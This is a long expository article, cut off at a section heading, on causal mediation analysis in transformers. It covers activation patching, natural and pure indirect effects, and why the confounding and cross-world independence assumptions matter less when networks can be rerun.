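# Causal mediation in densely connected neural networks: the no-unobserved-confounding assumption and the limits of attributing behaviour to components

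## How an indirect effect is measured inside a network

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed it for questions about people. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

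Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work, have applied the method to language models. In their version, the drug corresponds to a change in the model's input text, and the aspirin to one internal component. The indirect effect measures how much of the change in the model's output passed through that component. When it is large, researchers usually say that the component "mediates" the behaviour, or is responsible for it. Whether this is justified depends on assumptions that statisticians worked out for patients and that only partly carry over to networks.

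### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then modifies these vectors. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with high weights to the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time, through a wide row of simple units called neurons.

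The parts do not hand their results to one another in single file. At each position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write a layer as two additions. If x is the stream that enters a layer with twelve heads, then

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

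x_next = z + MLP(z)

where each h is the output of one head, and the stream x_next goes on to the following layer. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities.

Because x appears by itself in the first equation, an early component's output stays available to all later ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore treat each attention head in a 70-billion-parameter model as having an edge to every later node. They also write the final logits as the sum of the outputs of all 80 MLPs and all 5,120 heads, divided by a scale factor and multiplied by the unembedding. If the scale factor is held fixed, each component has a direct linear connection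 to the output, as well as its indirect connections through later components.

"Densely connected" here means that each component has many others upstream or downstream of it, and none is the only route from input to output. In GPT-2 small, 132 heads in later layers and twelve MLPs can read what a first-layer head writes. A head in the last layer has 132 heads and eleven MLPs upstream, any of which may have shaped its input. The residual stream also carries other information past each head or MLP, and the other heads in a layer work from the same input. A transformer head therefore has thousands of alternative routes around it, compared with the single alternative to the aspirin route for Pearl's patients. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call these other routes the bypass.

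### Treatment, mediator and outcome

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose a task simple enough to analyse. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A model can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these, the name mover heads, are in the late layers. They attend from the end of the sentence back to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream.

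In this example, the treatment is a pair of prompts. The clean prompt, a, is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt, a', has the same grammar but lacks the information the task needs; Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The mediator, M, is the output of one component, such as a particular head, and M(a) is its value on the clean prompt. The outcome, Y, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On the corrupted prompt, Y still compares "Mary" with "John", but neither name occurs in the text, which gives the model little basis for favouring either.

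Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two main reasons for measuring the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" rather than the probability of "Mary". First, if a component raises the logits of all names equally, its effect cancels out, so the difference captures only what distinguishes Mary from John. Second, each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the difference responds roughly linearly to each addition. Probabilities respond less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, if the corrupted prompt makes the model give the wrong name the higher logit, any replacement that damages the model and so flattens its predictions will appear to help the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

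### Activation patching

Researchers measure an indirect effect with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt while replacing a component's value with the value it takes on another prompt. Doing this for a single head takes three passes through the network.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the outcome, Y(a).
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. Record the outcome, Y(a'), and save the head's output, M(a').
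3. Run the model on the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output with the saved M(a'). Let all later components compute as usual from the altered stream, and record the outcome, Y(a, M(a')).

The notation in the third step means "the prompt is a, but the mediator has the value it would have had under a'". No ordinary run of the model produces this combination. To test every head in GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts, a researcher repeats only the third step, once for each of the 144 heads.

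The first two passes already give the total effect (TE) of changing the prompt:

TE = Y(a) − Y(a')

The first and third give the natural indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a'))

Here Y(a, M(a)) is just Y(a), since a head left alone on the clean prompt takes its clean value. Interpretability researchers call this version of the experiment noising, because it puts a corrupted value into a clean run and looks for what breaks. The reverse is denoising. It puts the clean value M(a) into the corrupted run, looks for what recovers, and gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

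PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))

In practice researchers average all three quantities over many pairs of prompts.

Noising and denoising measure the same effect in a purely linear system, but their results can differ widely in a transformer, which is not linear. Using 1,000 pairs of name prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised head 9 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and found an average NIE of 0.99 logits. Denoising the same head on the same pairs gave a PIE of 0.20. The difference is the interaction term, which reflects how much the head's effect depends on what the bypass carries. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it.

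Each indirect effect, added to the right direct effect, gives the total effect, Y(a) − Y(a'). The NIE pairs with the pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), which is the effect of changing the prompt while the head stays at its corrupted value. When the two are added, the term Y(a, M(a')) cancels. The PIE pairs with Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)), which is the effect of changing the prompt while the head stays at its clean value. The PIE and the pure direct effect need not add up to the total.

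All these quantities concern the difference between two particular prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation identifies those that register the language, but may miss those that recall the fact. A head that produces the same output on both prompts has an indirect effect of zero, however much the model relies on it. Replacing "Mary" and "John" with three unrelated names removes the repeated name as well as the answer, so it exposes the heads that detect duplicates. Only swapping the two names keeps a duplicate in the sentence, so it does not expose heads that detect only whether some name is repeated.

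Researchers can also overwrite a component with zeros, or with its average over many prompts. These tests disable the component, but they do not strictly measure an NIE or a PIE, because the inserted value does not come from running the network on a second prompt.

### Where the quantities came from, and their names

In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland set out the counterfactual treatment of direct and indirect effects in epidemiology. They used the terms "pure" and "total", and Pearl later replaced "pure" with "natural" (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*). Pearl's 2001 paper gave the effects a general definition for nonlinear systems, so it suits neural networks. Pearl also acknowledged a practical obstacle that Robins and Greenland had pointed out. Measuring a natural effect in people would require testing the same patients twice,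 once with the treatment and once without, and an experiment on two separate groups cannot replace this, however well it is randomised.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, observed that a language model removes this obstacle because a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention. They used the method to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to its value under "man". In a similar analysis of attention heads, using a second set of sentences, intervening on ten of GPT-2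 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. Results like this led researchers to hope that a few components might account for a given behaviour.

The framework has become common enough that *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organises a survey of mechanistic interpretability around it. The survey treats a network's computation graph as a causal graph in which any neuron, head, layer or group of these can be a mediator, and it classifies studies by the kind of mediator chosen. The procedure has also become a routine software feature. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining reward models (networks that score a chatbot's answers), uses noising by default, with the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected answer as the corrupted one.

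The vocabulary did not settle along the way, and a reader who compares papers has to check the formula each time.

| Quantity | Experiment | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) | Noising | "Total indirect effect" in Robins and Greenland; "natural indirect effect" in Vaidvanathan and colleagues; "indirect effect" in Mueller and colleagues, if their normal run uses the clean prompt |
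| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) | Denoising | "Pure indirect effect" in Robins and Greenland and in Vaidvanathan and colleagues; "natural indirect effect" in Pearl and in Vig and colleagues |

So some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the first row and others for the second. Here it always means the first. The labels also depend on which prompt counts as the treatment. Vig and colleagues treat the change from "nurse" to "man" as the treatment, which puts their indirect effect in the second row. Someone who took "nurse" as the clean prompt, because the bias appears there, would classify the same experiment as noising, with the sign reversed. Lieberum and colleagues call the result of patching a node that node's "total effect", since it includes all the node's effects through later components.

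Anyone with the model and the two prompts can repeat the passes and get the same numbers, up to rounding. Drawing a conclusion about the component from those numbers is more doubtful. In Pearl's aspirin example, that step requires first ruling out confounders, such as an illness that both leads patients to take aspirin and slows their recovery. In a network where nearly every component shares its upstream causes with the output, and where the bypass is always open, what must be true before a large indirect effect shows that this component carries the behaviour?

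## What the no-unobserved-confounding assumption says

A confounder is a variable that influences two others, making them correlated even if neither causes the other. In a mediation analysis, it can influence treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, or mediator and outcome. Confounding between mediator and outcome is the hardest to rule out, because researchers who study people can usually assign the treatment but not the mediator.

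### An experiment on news and tolerance

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, reanalysed an experiment by the political scientists Nelson, Clawson and Oxley. In it, 136 students watched a local newscast that ended with a story about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. For 67 randomly chosen students, the story presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and for the other 69, as a threat to public order. The students then rated their tolerance for the Klan's speeches and rallies on seven-point scales, and answered questions about how much they valued free speech and public order. Nelson and colleagues expected the framing to change tolerance by changing these more general attitudes.

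In the notation used for networks, a is the public order story, a' is the free speech story, M is the importance a student attaches to public order, and Y is tolerance. Students who saw the public order story averaged 5.43 for the importance of order and 2.59 for tolerance, compared with 4.75 and 3.13 for students who saw the free speech story. The total effect on tolerance was therefore −0.54 (95% confidence interval −1.21 to 0.13). Imai and colleagues estimated the NIE at −0.45 and the PIE at −0.57. On these figures, the importance students attach to public order accounts for nearly all of the story's effect on tolerance.

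The figures have a causal meaning only if nothing else links the attitude to tolerance. The experimenters assigned the newscast, but the students already had political views. As Imai and colleagues point out, conservative citizens tend to care more about public order and sometimes have more sympathy for groups like the Klan. Ideology could then make the attitude and tolerance correlate among students who saw the same newscast, even if neither affected the other.

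This confounder pushes attitude and tolerance in the same direction. Because the estimated effect of the attitude on tolerance is negative, the confounder would hide part of a real effect. A trait that made students value order more and tolerate the Klan less would make the estimate more negative, and could produce the whole estimate by itself. Sensitivity analysis, covered in a later section, calculates how strong such a trait would have to be.

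Researchers can't patch a student's attitude as they can patch an activation in a network. For a student who watched the public order story, they observe only Y(a, M(a)). They can't observe Y(a, M(a')), the tolerance this student would show after the same story but with the attitude that the free speech story would have produced. They have to estimate it from other students, and the assumptions of mediation analysis are the conditions under which those students are a fair substitute.

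### The four conditions

Pearl's 2001 paper gave conditions under which the substitution works. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) lists four such conditions. C stands for observed characteristics that the treatment cannot have changed, such as age, or ideology measured before treatment. Y(a, m) is the outcome a person would have if the treatment were a and the mediator were m. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

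| Condition | In symbols | In the newscast experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment–outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C | The two groups would be equally tolerant if they saw the same story and held the same attitude |
| No mediator–outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⊥ M, given A = a and C | Among students who saw the same story, those who value order highly and those who do not would be equally tolerant if they held the same attitude |
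| No treatment–mediator confounding | M(a) ⊥ A, given C | The two groups would value order equally if they saw the same story |
| Cross-world independence | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a'), given C | How much a student would value order after the free speech story is no guide to how tolerant that student would be after the public order story, with the attitude held fixed |

"No unobserved confounding" usually refers to the first three conditions, though in discussions of mediation it often refers only to the second. The second condition fails if ideology affects both attitude and tolerance but is missing from C. Including ideology in C keeps it from distorting the comparison, because researchers then compare conservatives with conservatives and liberals with liberals.

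Imai and colleagues use a shorter set, which they call sequential ignorability. It has two parts, and a and a' may be the same treatment or different ones:

{Y(a', m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given C

Y(a', m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and C

The first line means that the newscast is as good as randomly assigned among students with the same C. The second means that the attitude is too, among students who have the same C and saw the same newscast. Imai and colleagues consider this version easier to interpret than Pearl's because a researcher can ask whether the mediator is "effectively randomly assigned".

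The second line assumes more than that reading may suggest. It covers the case in which a and a' differ, so it includes a claim about the attitude a student has after one story and the tolerance the same student would have shown after the other. By the first line, students who saw story a are typical of all students with the same C, so an independence that holds among them holds for everyone with that C. This is the fourth condition in the table. Sequential ignorability thus implies Pearl's conditions. The reverse does not always hold, but Imai and colleagues show that the two are equivalent in the usual case, where researchers randomise the treatment and want both indirect effects.

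Pearl's four conditions also overlap. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) shows that a randomised treatment and cross-world independence are enough to recover the effect, without a separate assumption about the mediator. This is because the fourth condition implies the second when it also covers the case a' = a.

The terms vary between papers here too. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) uses "sequential ignorability" for the three no-confounding conditions alone and lists cross-world independence separately. It describes all four assumptions as untestable.

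Both sets also require positivity and consistency. Positivity means that every value of the mediator can occur under either treatment at every value of C. If no conservative student who saw the public order story rated order as unimportant, the data contain nobody from whom to estimate such a student's tolerance. Consistency means that setting the mediator to a value has the same result as that value arising naturally. It would fail if an experimenter could lower a student's concern for order only by a method, such as a lecture, that also changed tolerance directly.

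### The identification formula

A causal quantity is identified if the assumptions and the available data determine it uniquely. In mediation, that quantity is the average of Y(a, M(a')). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows which condition justifies each part of the formula. Among people with the same C, the derivation is as follows.

1. Sort people by the value m that their mediator would take under a'. The average of Y(a, M(a')) is then the sum, over all m, of E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] × P(M(a') = m). This step needs no assumption about confounding.
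2. By cross-world independence, people whose mediator would be m under a' have the same average Y(a, m) as everyone else. The first factor becomes E[Y(a, m)].
3. With no treatment–outcome and no mediator–outcome confounding, E[Y(a, m)] equals the average outcome of the people who actually received a and actually had mediator value m.
4. With no treatment–mediator confounding, P(M(a') = m) equals the proportion of people with value m among those who actually received a'.

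Averaging over C as well gives

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m, C = c] × P(M = m | A = a', C = c) × P(C = c)

and the indirect effect follows by subtraction:

NIE = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m, C = c] × {P(M = m | A = a, C = c) − P(M = m | A = a', C = c)} × P(C = c)

Everything on the right-hand side is observable. The formula takes the tolerance of students who saw the public order story, separately for each attitude. The NIE is the difference between two averages of these figures, one weighted by the mix of attitudes found after the public order story and the other by the mix found after the free speech story.

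Suppose, for example, that there are only two attitudes, and that 60% of students value order highly after the public order story but 40% do after the other. Suppose also that, among those who saw the public order story, tolerance averages 2.2 for students who value order highly and 3.2 for the rest. The first average is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 2.6, and the second is 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 2.8, so the NIE is −0.2. With two attitudes, the NIE equals the story's effect on the share of students who value order highly, 0.2, times the difference in average tolerance between those students and the rest, −1.0.

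Confounding enters through that −1.0. It is a difference between students, but the formula uses it as if it were the change that would occur in one student who came to value order more. Anyone can compute the formula from the data whether or not the conditions hold, but if they fail, the result may not equal the indirect effect.

### What randomising the treatment secures

When treatment is randomly assigned, the people who receive a and those who receive a' differ only by chance. As Ding and VanderWeele note, this guarantees the first and third conditions. It also identifies the total effect and the effect of the treatment on the mediator. It does not guarantee the second or fourth condition, because the mediator values are not randomly assigned.

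Medical trials have the same problem. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial that randomly assigned infants at high risk of peanut allergy either to eat peanuts or to avoid them. Among the 530 infants whose skin tests were negative at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts had the allergy at 60 months, against 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator was the ratio of two kinds of antibody in the blood, a marker of how the immune system had adapted. Under the usual assumptions, the paper estimates that the direct effect accounts for 6.6 percentage points of the 11.8-point difference, which leaves about 5.2 points for the route through the antibodies. But the trial did not randomise the antibody ratio. If an inherited feature of the immune system affected both the ratio and the allergy, the division between the two routes would be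 wrong, although the 11.8-point total would still be correct.

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) calculates the range of indirect effects compatible with the data when only the treatment is randomised, for a mediator and an outcome that each take two values. Before any experiment, the indirect effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Randomising the treatment can narrow this range, but the range always includes zero, so the experiment cannot show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative, however large it is.

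An indirect effect of zero is consistent with any results from such an experiment. Even if the mediator had no effect on anyone's outcome, the treatment could change the mediator and the outcome separately, and an unobserved trait that influences both could produce any remaining association between them. This explanation can reproduce all the data, so only an assumption about the unobserved trait can rule it out.

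Restricting the model to the linear equations that psychologists commonly use for mediation does not help. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto considered this case with a randomised treatment but no assumption about mediator–outcome confounding. The data are then consistent with an indirect effect of any size, positive or negative.

### The recanting witness

Researchers can deal with variables that influence both mediator and outcome by measuring them all and including them in C, but this works only if the treatment cannot change those variables, as with ideology before the newscast.

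Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their example AZT can cause pneumonia, doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both pneumonia and antibiotics affect survival. How much of AZT's effect on survival passes through the antibiotics? Write A for AZT, L for pneumonia, M for antibiotics and Y for survival. In its general form the graph has four nodes and six arrows:

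A → L, A → M, A → Y, L → M, L → Y, M → Y

Pneumonia affects survival through the mediator (L → M → Y) and also round it (L → Y). Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because the calculation requires it to tell two stories. To find Y(a, M(a')), the patient must have the pneumonia status that goes with AZT on the path L → Y, and the status that goes with no AZT on the path L → M → Y. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, write this out as equations, in which each ε stands for all other influences on a variable:

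M(a') = f_M(a', L(a'), ε_M)

Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, L(a), ε_Y)

The first equation contains L(a') and the second contains L(a). These are the same patient's pneumonia status with and without the drug, and they are generally related, since a frail patient may catch pneumonia either way. So M(a') and Y(a, m) are related too, and the fourth condition fails. Measuring L does not restore the condition, because the answer depends on the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a'), and a researcher can only record one of them for each patient, who either takes AZT or does not.

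Avin and colleagues proved this by constructing two models that give the same result in every possible experiment but different values for the effect. In the pneumonia example, the two models would be two populations, each made up of three equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Population 1: without AZT / with AZT | Population 2: without AZT / with AZT |
|---|---|---|
| First | pneumonia / none | pneumonia / pneumonia |
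| Second | none / pneumonia | none / pneumonia |
| Third | none / pneumonia | none / none |

In both populations, one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT, so no trial can distinguish the populations. For simplicity, suppose doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients with pneumonia, and patients die only from untreated pneumonia. Everyone on AZT then survives, because everyone who needs antibiotics receives them.

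If all patients take AZT but receive only the antibiotics they would have received without it, the patients who die are those who get pneumonia only when they take AZT. They make up two thirds of population 1 (the second and third types) and one third of population 2 (the second type only), and these fractions are the indirect effects on survival. A researcher who had measured pneumonia in every patient, and had run every trial that directly sets AZT, pneumonia and antibiotics, would still not know which value was correct.

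The word "unobserved" in the assumption's name is therefore misleading, because a confounder downstream of the treatment can prevent identification of the effect even when it is observed. In the AZT example, the drug also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. The headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so experiments can identify the effect along that route. In a transformer, by contrast, any early component that feeds both the patched head and the bypass occupies the same position in the graph as pneumonia.

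Extra assumptions can make the calculation possible. If all the relationships are linear, the treatment shifts L by the same amount in everyone, so L(a') determines L(a). Imai, Keele and Yamamoto describe another approach, due to Robins. It allows researchers to adjust for L but requires the treatment's direct effect on each person to be the same at every value of the mediator. They note that other statisticians have called this requirement "very restrictive and unrealistic".

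### Why no experiment on people can test cross-world independence

Suppose researchers could randomise the mediator as well as the treatment. In one group they would set the newscast to a and the attitude to m, which would show the distribution of Y(a, m). In a second group they would show the other newscast and record M(a'). They would then know how each quantity varies across students, but not whether students with a high M(a') also have a high Y(a, m), because no student belongs to both groups. Cross-world independence is a claim about this relationship. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, describes it as ruling out unobserved confounding between variables in different counterfactual situations, and notes that even studies that randomise both treatment and mediator need it.

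Robins and Richardson (2010) pointed out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that, without further assumptions, the average of Y(a, M(a')) does not correspond to the result of any randomised experiment on treatment, mediator and outcome. They also constructed a case in which the identification formula gives the wrong direct effect and no experiment on these three variables could reveal the error.

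Whether to accept cross-world independence depends on how we interpret the causal graph. Under Pearl's structural model, the unmeasured influences on each variable are independent of those on every other, so cross-world independence follows for a simple graph of treatment, mediator and outcome. Under an older model by Robins, the same graph implies independence only between quantities that could arise under the same treatment. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) calls Robins's model "ontologically liberal, but epistemologically conservative" because it lets us define Y(a, M(a')) but identifies only what experiments could in principle verify.

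Robins and Richardson report one argument for Pearl's side, that any dependence between counterfactuals must come from common causes, which a complete graph would include. Critics reply that a prediction is not scientific if no experiment could refute it. Robins and Richardson do not consider this decisive either, because many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or impractical, and rely on untestable assumptions of their own.

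The condition can fail even without ordinary confounding or a recanting witness. In a hypothetical example from Andrews and Didelez, the treatment is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. A genetic marker damages the natural knee, which slows walking in people who do not have surgery. An artificial knee removes this effect, but the marker also impairs healing, so after surgery it causes scarring, which lowers quality of life without affecting walking speed. In people without surgery, the marker affects quality of life only through walking speed. It therefore does not confound the two within either group, and the first three conditions hold. But it links a person's walking speed without surgery to the same person's quality of life with surgery, and the NIE combines those two quantities.

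Andrews and Didelez then simulated 327,680 versions of this example to see how large the formula's errors could be. For a continuous measure of quality of life, the errors reached 3.3 points, or about three standard deviations of the variation the model left unexplained. For a yes-or-no measure, they stayed within 0.04, but the relative error reached almost 70%. The errors were largest where treatment, mediator and marker interacted strongly.

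Researchers can report bounds without assuming cross-world independence. Breum and colleagues prove that, with a single mediator, the bounds on the direct effect are never wider when only this assumption fails than when randomised treatment is the only assumption. Those bounds can still be wide, and in one of Andrews and Didelez's simulations the direct effect could lie anywhere between −0.42 and 0.57. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) reports an applied case in which the bounds on the indirect effect included zero.

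To check the condition directly, researchers would have to test the same person under both treatments in a crossover trial. Andrews and Didelez note that nothing must carry over from the first treatment to the second. The newscast experiment cannot meet this requirement, because a student who has watched one newscast cannot go back to not having seen it.

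## When intervening on the network makes the assumption unnecessary

A researcher can run a language model on a second prompt as if it had never processed the first, because the weights stay the same and each run starts from the same state. This removes the obstacle that makes cross-world independence untestable in people, and many interpretability researchers treat a network as a system with no unobserved confounders. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, however, argue that the residual stream gives every component a recanting witness, the kind of variable that prevents identification of an indirect effect. This argument is compatible with the other researchers' position because it concerns what can be inferred from experiments that use each unit only once, not what can be computed by rerunning a model.

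### A causal model with nothing unmeasured

In a structural causal model, exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and every other variable, called endogenous, is a fixed function of the rest. In the newscast experiment, the exogenous variables include everything unmeasured about the students, such as their upbringing or their mood that day. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, treats a transformer's prompt as exogenous and its activations and outputs as endogenous. One of its headings is "the compute graph is the causal graph". Mueller and colleagues likewise call the computation graph "by definition, the full causal graph" from input to output.

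*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on evaluating causal claims about networks, writes out a small example with an input X, two layers of activations and an output:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

These equations have none of the ε terms that Andrews and Didelez used for unmeasured influences on people. Unobserved confounding arises when those terms are related, for example because one unmeasured trait contributes to both ε_M and ε_Y. Once a researcher has chosen a network's prompt, no unmeasured influences remain to cause such confounding.

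Some networks do use random numbers. Diffusion image generators start from noise, and chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities. McGrath and colleagues point out that one can add each source of noise to the causal model as another exogenous variable. A researcher who saves the random numbers can reuse them in the next run, which makes the noise another observed input.

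The graph's arrows are also less doubtful than in studies of people, where researchers draw them from background knowledge and may get them wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables and a function for each one. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first while holding the rest fixed can change the second. Anyone with the network's code can therefore derive the graph from the functions. Geiger and colleagues add that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of weather, brains or economies. McGrath and colleagues make a similar comparison, but note that the individual parameters "have no obvious meaning". The difficulty is therefore in working out what the variables stand for, rather than which ones affect which.

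A network's components can still have common causes. An early head in GPT-2 small may write something that a name mover head reads and that also reaches the output by another route. By the ordinary definition, the early head is then a confounder of the name mover head and the output, and it will make their recorded values correlate. This confounder is observed, however, and patching the name mover head breaks the link between the two heads. As McGrath and colleagues describe it, an intervention removes all the arrows into a variable and replaces its function with a constant. The early head can still affect the output by the other route, but it no longer influences the patched head's value. Confounding inside a network therefore matters to anyone who reads activations without setting them, but it does not distort the result of a patch.

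This argument works only for people who have the weights and can edit activations during a run. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model is closer to the position of the researchers with the newscast. Such a user can assign the treatment and observe the outcome, but cannot even see the mediator.

### Patching as a crossover experiment

A natural way to study an indirect effect in people is to run two experiments, one showing that the treatment changes the mediator and another showing that changing the mediator changes the outcome. In their 2013 paper on experimental designs, Imai and colleagues warn that this can fail even when both experiments are perfect. Suppose that on one prompt the treatment raises a head's activation by 3, and each unit of activation lowers the outcome by 1. On another prompt the treatment lowers the activation by 1, and each unit raises the outcome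 by 3. On average, the treatment raises the activation by 1 and each unit raises the outcome by 1, yet the indirect effect is −3 on both prompts. Averages from separate experiments don't show which change in the mediator goes with which response to it.

The crossover design keeps that information by using each person twice. Pearl had mentioned the design in passing in 2001.

1. Choose at random whether a person starts with a or a'.
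2. Give that treatment, and record the mediator and then the outcome.
3. Give the same person the other treatment, while holding the mediator at the value from step 2.
4. Record the outcome again.

In the first period, a person receives treatment a', and we observe the mediator M(a') and the outcome Y(a', M(a')). In the second period, we switch the treatment to a but hold the mediator at M(a'), so we observe Y(a, M(a')), which ordinary experiments never produce. Activation patching follows the same procedure, with a pair of prompts in place of a person.

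| Starting treatment | First period | Second period | In a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a' | Y(a', M(a')) | Y(a, M(a')) | Run the corrupted prompt, save the head's output, patch it into the clean run (noising) |
| a | Y(a, M(a)) | Y(a', M(a)) | Run the clean prompt, save the head's output, patch it into the corrupted run (denoising) |

Imai and colleagues show that the average indirect effects can be calculated by subtraction. The NIE is the average first-period outcome of people who started with a, minus the average second-period outcome of people who started with a'. The PIE is the average second-period outcome of people who started with a, minus the average first-period outcome of people who started with a'.

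Each person supplies only two of the four outcomes, so both formulas compare groups, and randomising the order makes those groups comparable. With a network, a researcher can obtain all four outcomes from the same pair of prompts. Randomisation is unnecessary because there are no groups to balance, and the effects hold for that pair as well as for an average over pairs. In people, individual effects require the design's assumptions to hold for each person, whereas average effects require them to hold only on average.

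Geiger and colleagues formalise this equivalence. They define total, direct and indirect effects in terms of interchange interventions, their name for patching in values from another input.

A researcher who patches a network can return it to the same state before each run, which is not possible with a human subject. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés under typically white or typically African American names, and the résumés with white names received more callbacks. Imai and colleagues suggest a crossover version that sends the real résumé of an African American applicant twice, first unchanged and then with only the name replaced by a white-sounding one. The name is the treatment and the applicant's qualifications are the mediator, so the second mailing gives the callback rate for a white-sounding name with the applicant's original qualifications. Because an employer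 who receives the same résumé twice may remember it, Imai and colleagues propose sending the two versions to different employers, matched at random, and comparing averages.

### The two assumptions the design still needs

The crossover design does not require sequential ignorability, but it does require consistency and no carryover from the first treatment to the second period. Imai and colleagues show that if neither can be assumed, the second period adds no information. For a binary mediator and outcome, the possible range of the indirect effect is then as wide as if the experiment had stopped after the first period.

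With people, researchers usually try to prevent carryover by waiting. Imai and colleagues describe an immigration survey in which Hainmueller and Hiscox questioned the same respondents twice, about two weeks apart, and found little carryover. Waiting is unnecessary with a feedforward network. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* explains, the input and the intervention together determine all the activations and the output, so the order of the runs makes no difference.

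The software around the network can still carry information from one run to the next. A program may reuse stored activations from an earlier run, or leave a patch in place by mistake. A model that works as an agent may write notes to a file in the first run and read them in the second, so the researcher has to restore the file too. Imai and colleagues suggest a partial test for carryover in experiments on people. The researcher leaves the mediator alone for some participants in the second period, and checks that their average outcome matches that of the people who received the same treatment in the first period. For a network, the researcher can rerun the clean prompt without a patch after all the other runs, and check that the result equals the original Y(a), up to rounding.

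Consistency is also less of a problem than with a student's attitudes, because overwriting an activation changes only the numbers at that point, and the later layers compute from the new values. Researchers can check this by patching a head's clean value into the clean run, which should leave the output unchanged. McGrath and colleagues rely on this identity to show that their ablation measure is a causal effect.

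No such check exists for the combination that matters, M(a') in the clean run, because the model never produces it without intervention. The researcher knows that the later layers received M(a') and processed it as the code specifies. But access to the network is not enough to determine whether M(a') represents the same thing in the clean run as in the corrupted run.

### The objection from the residual stream

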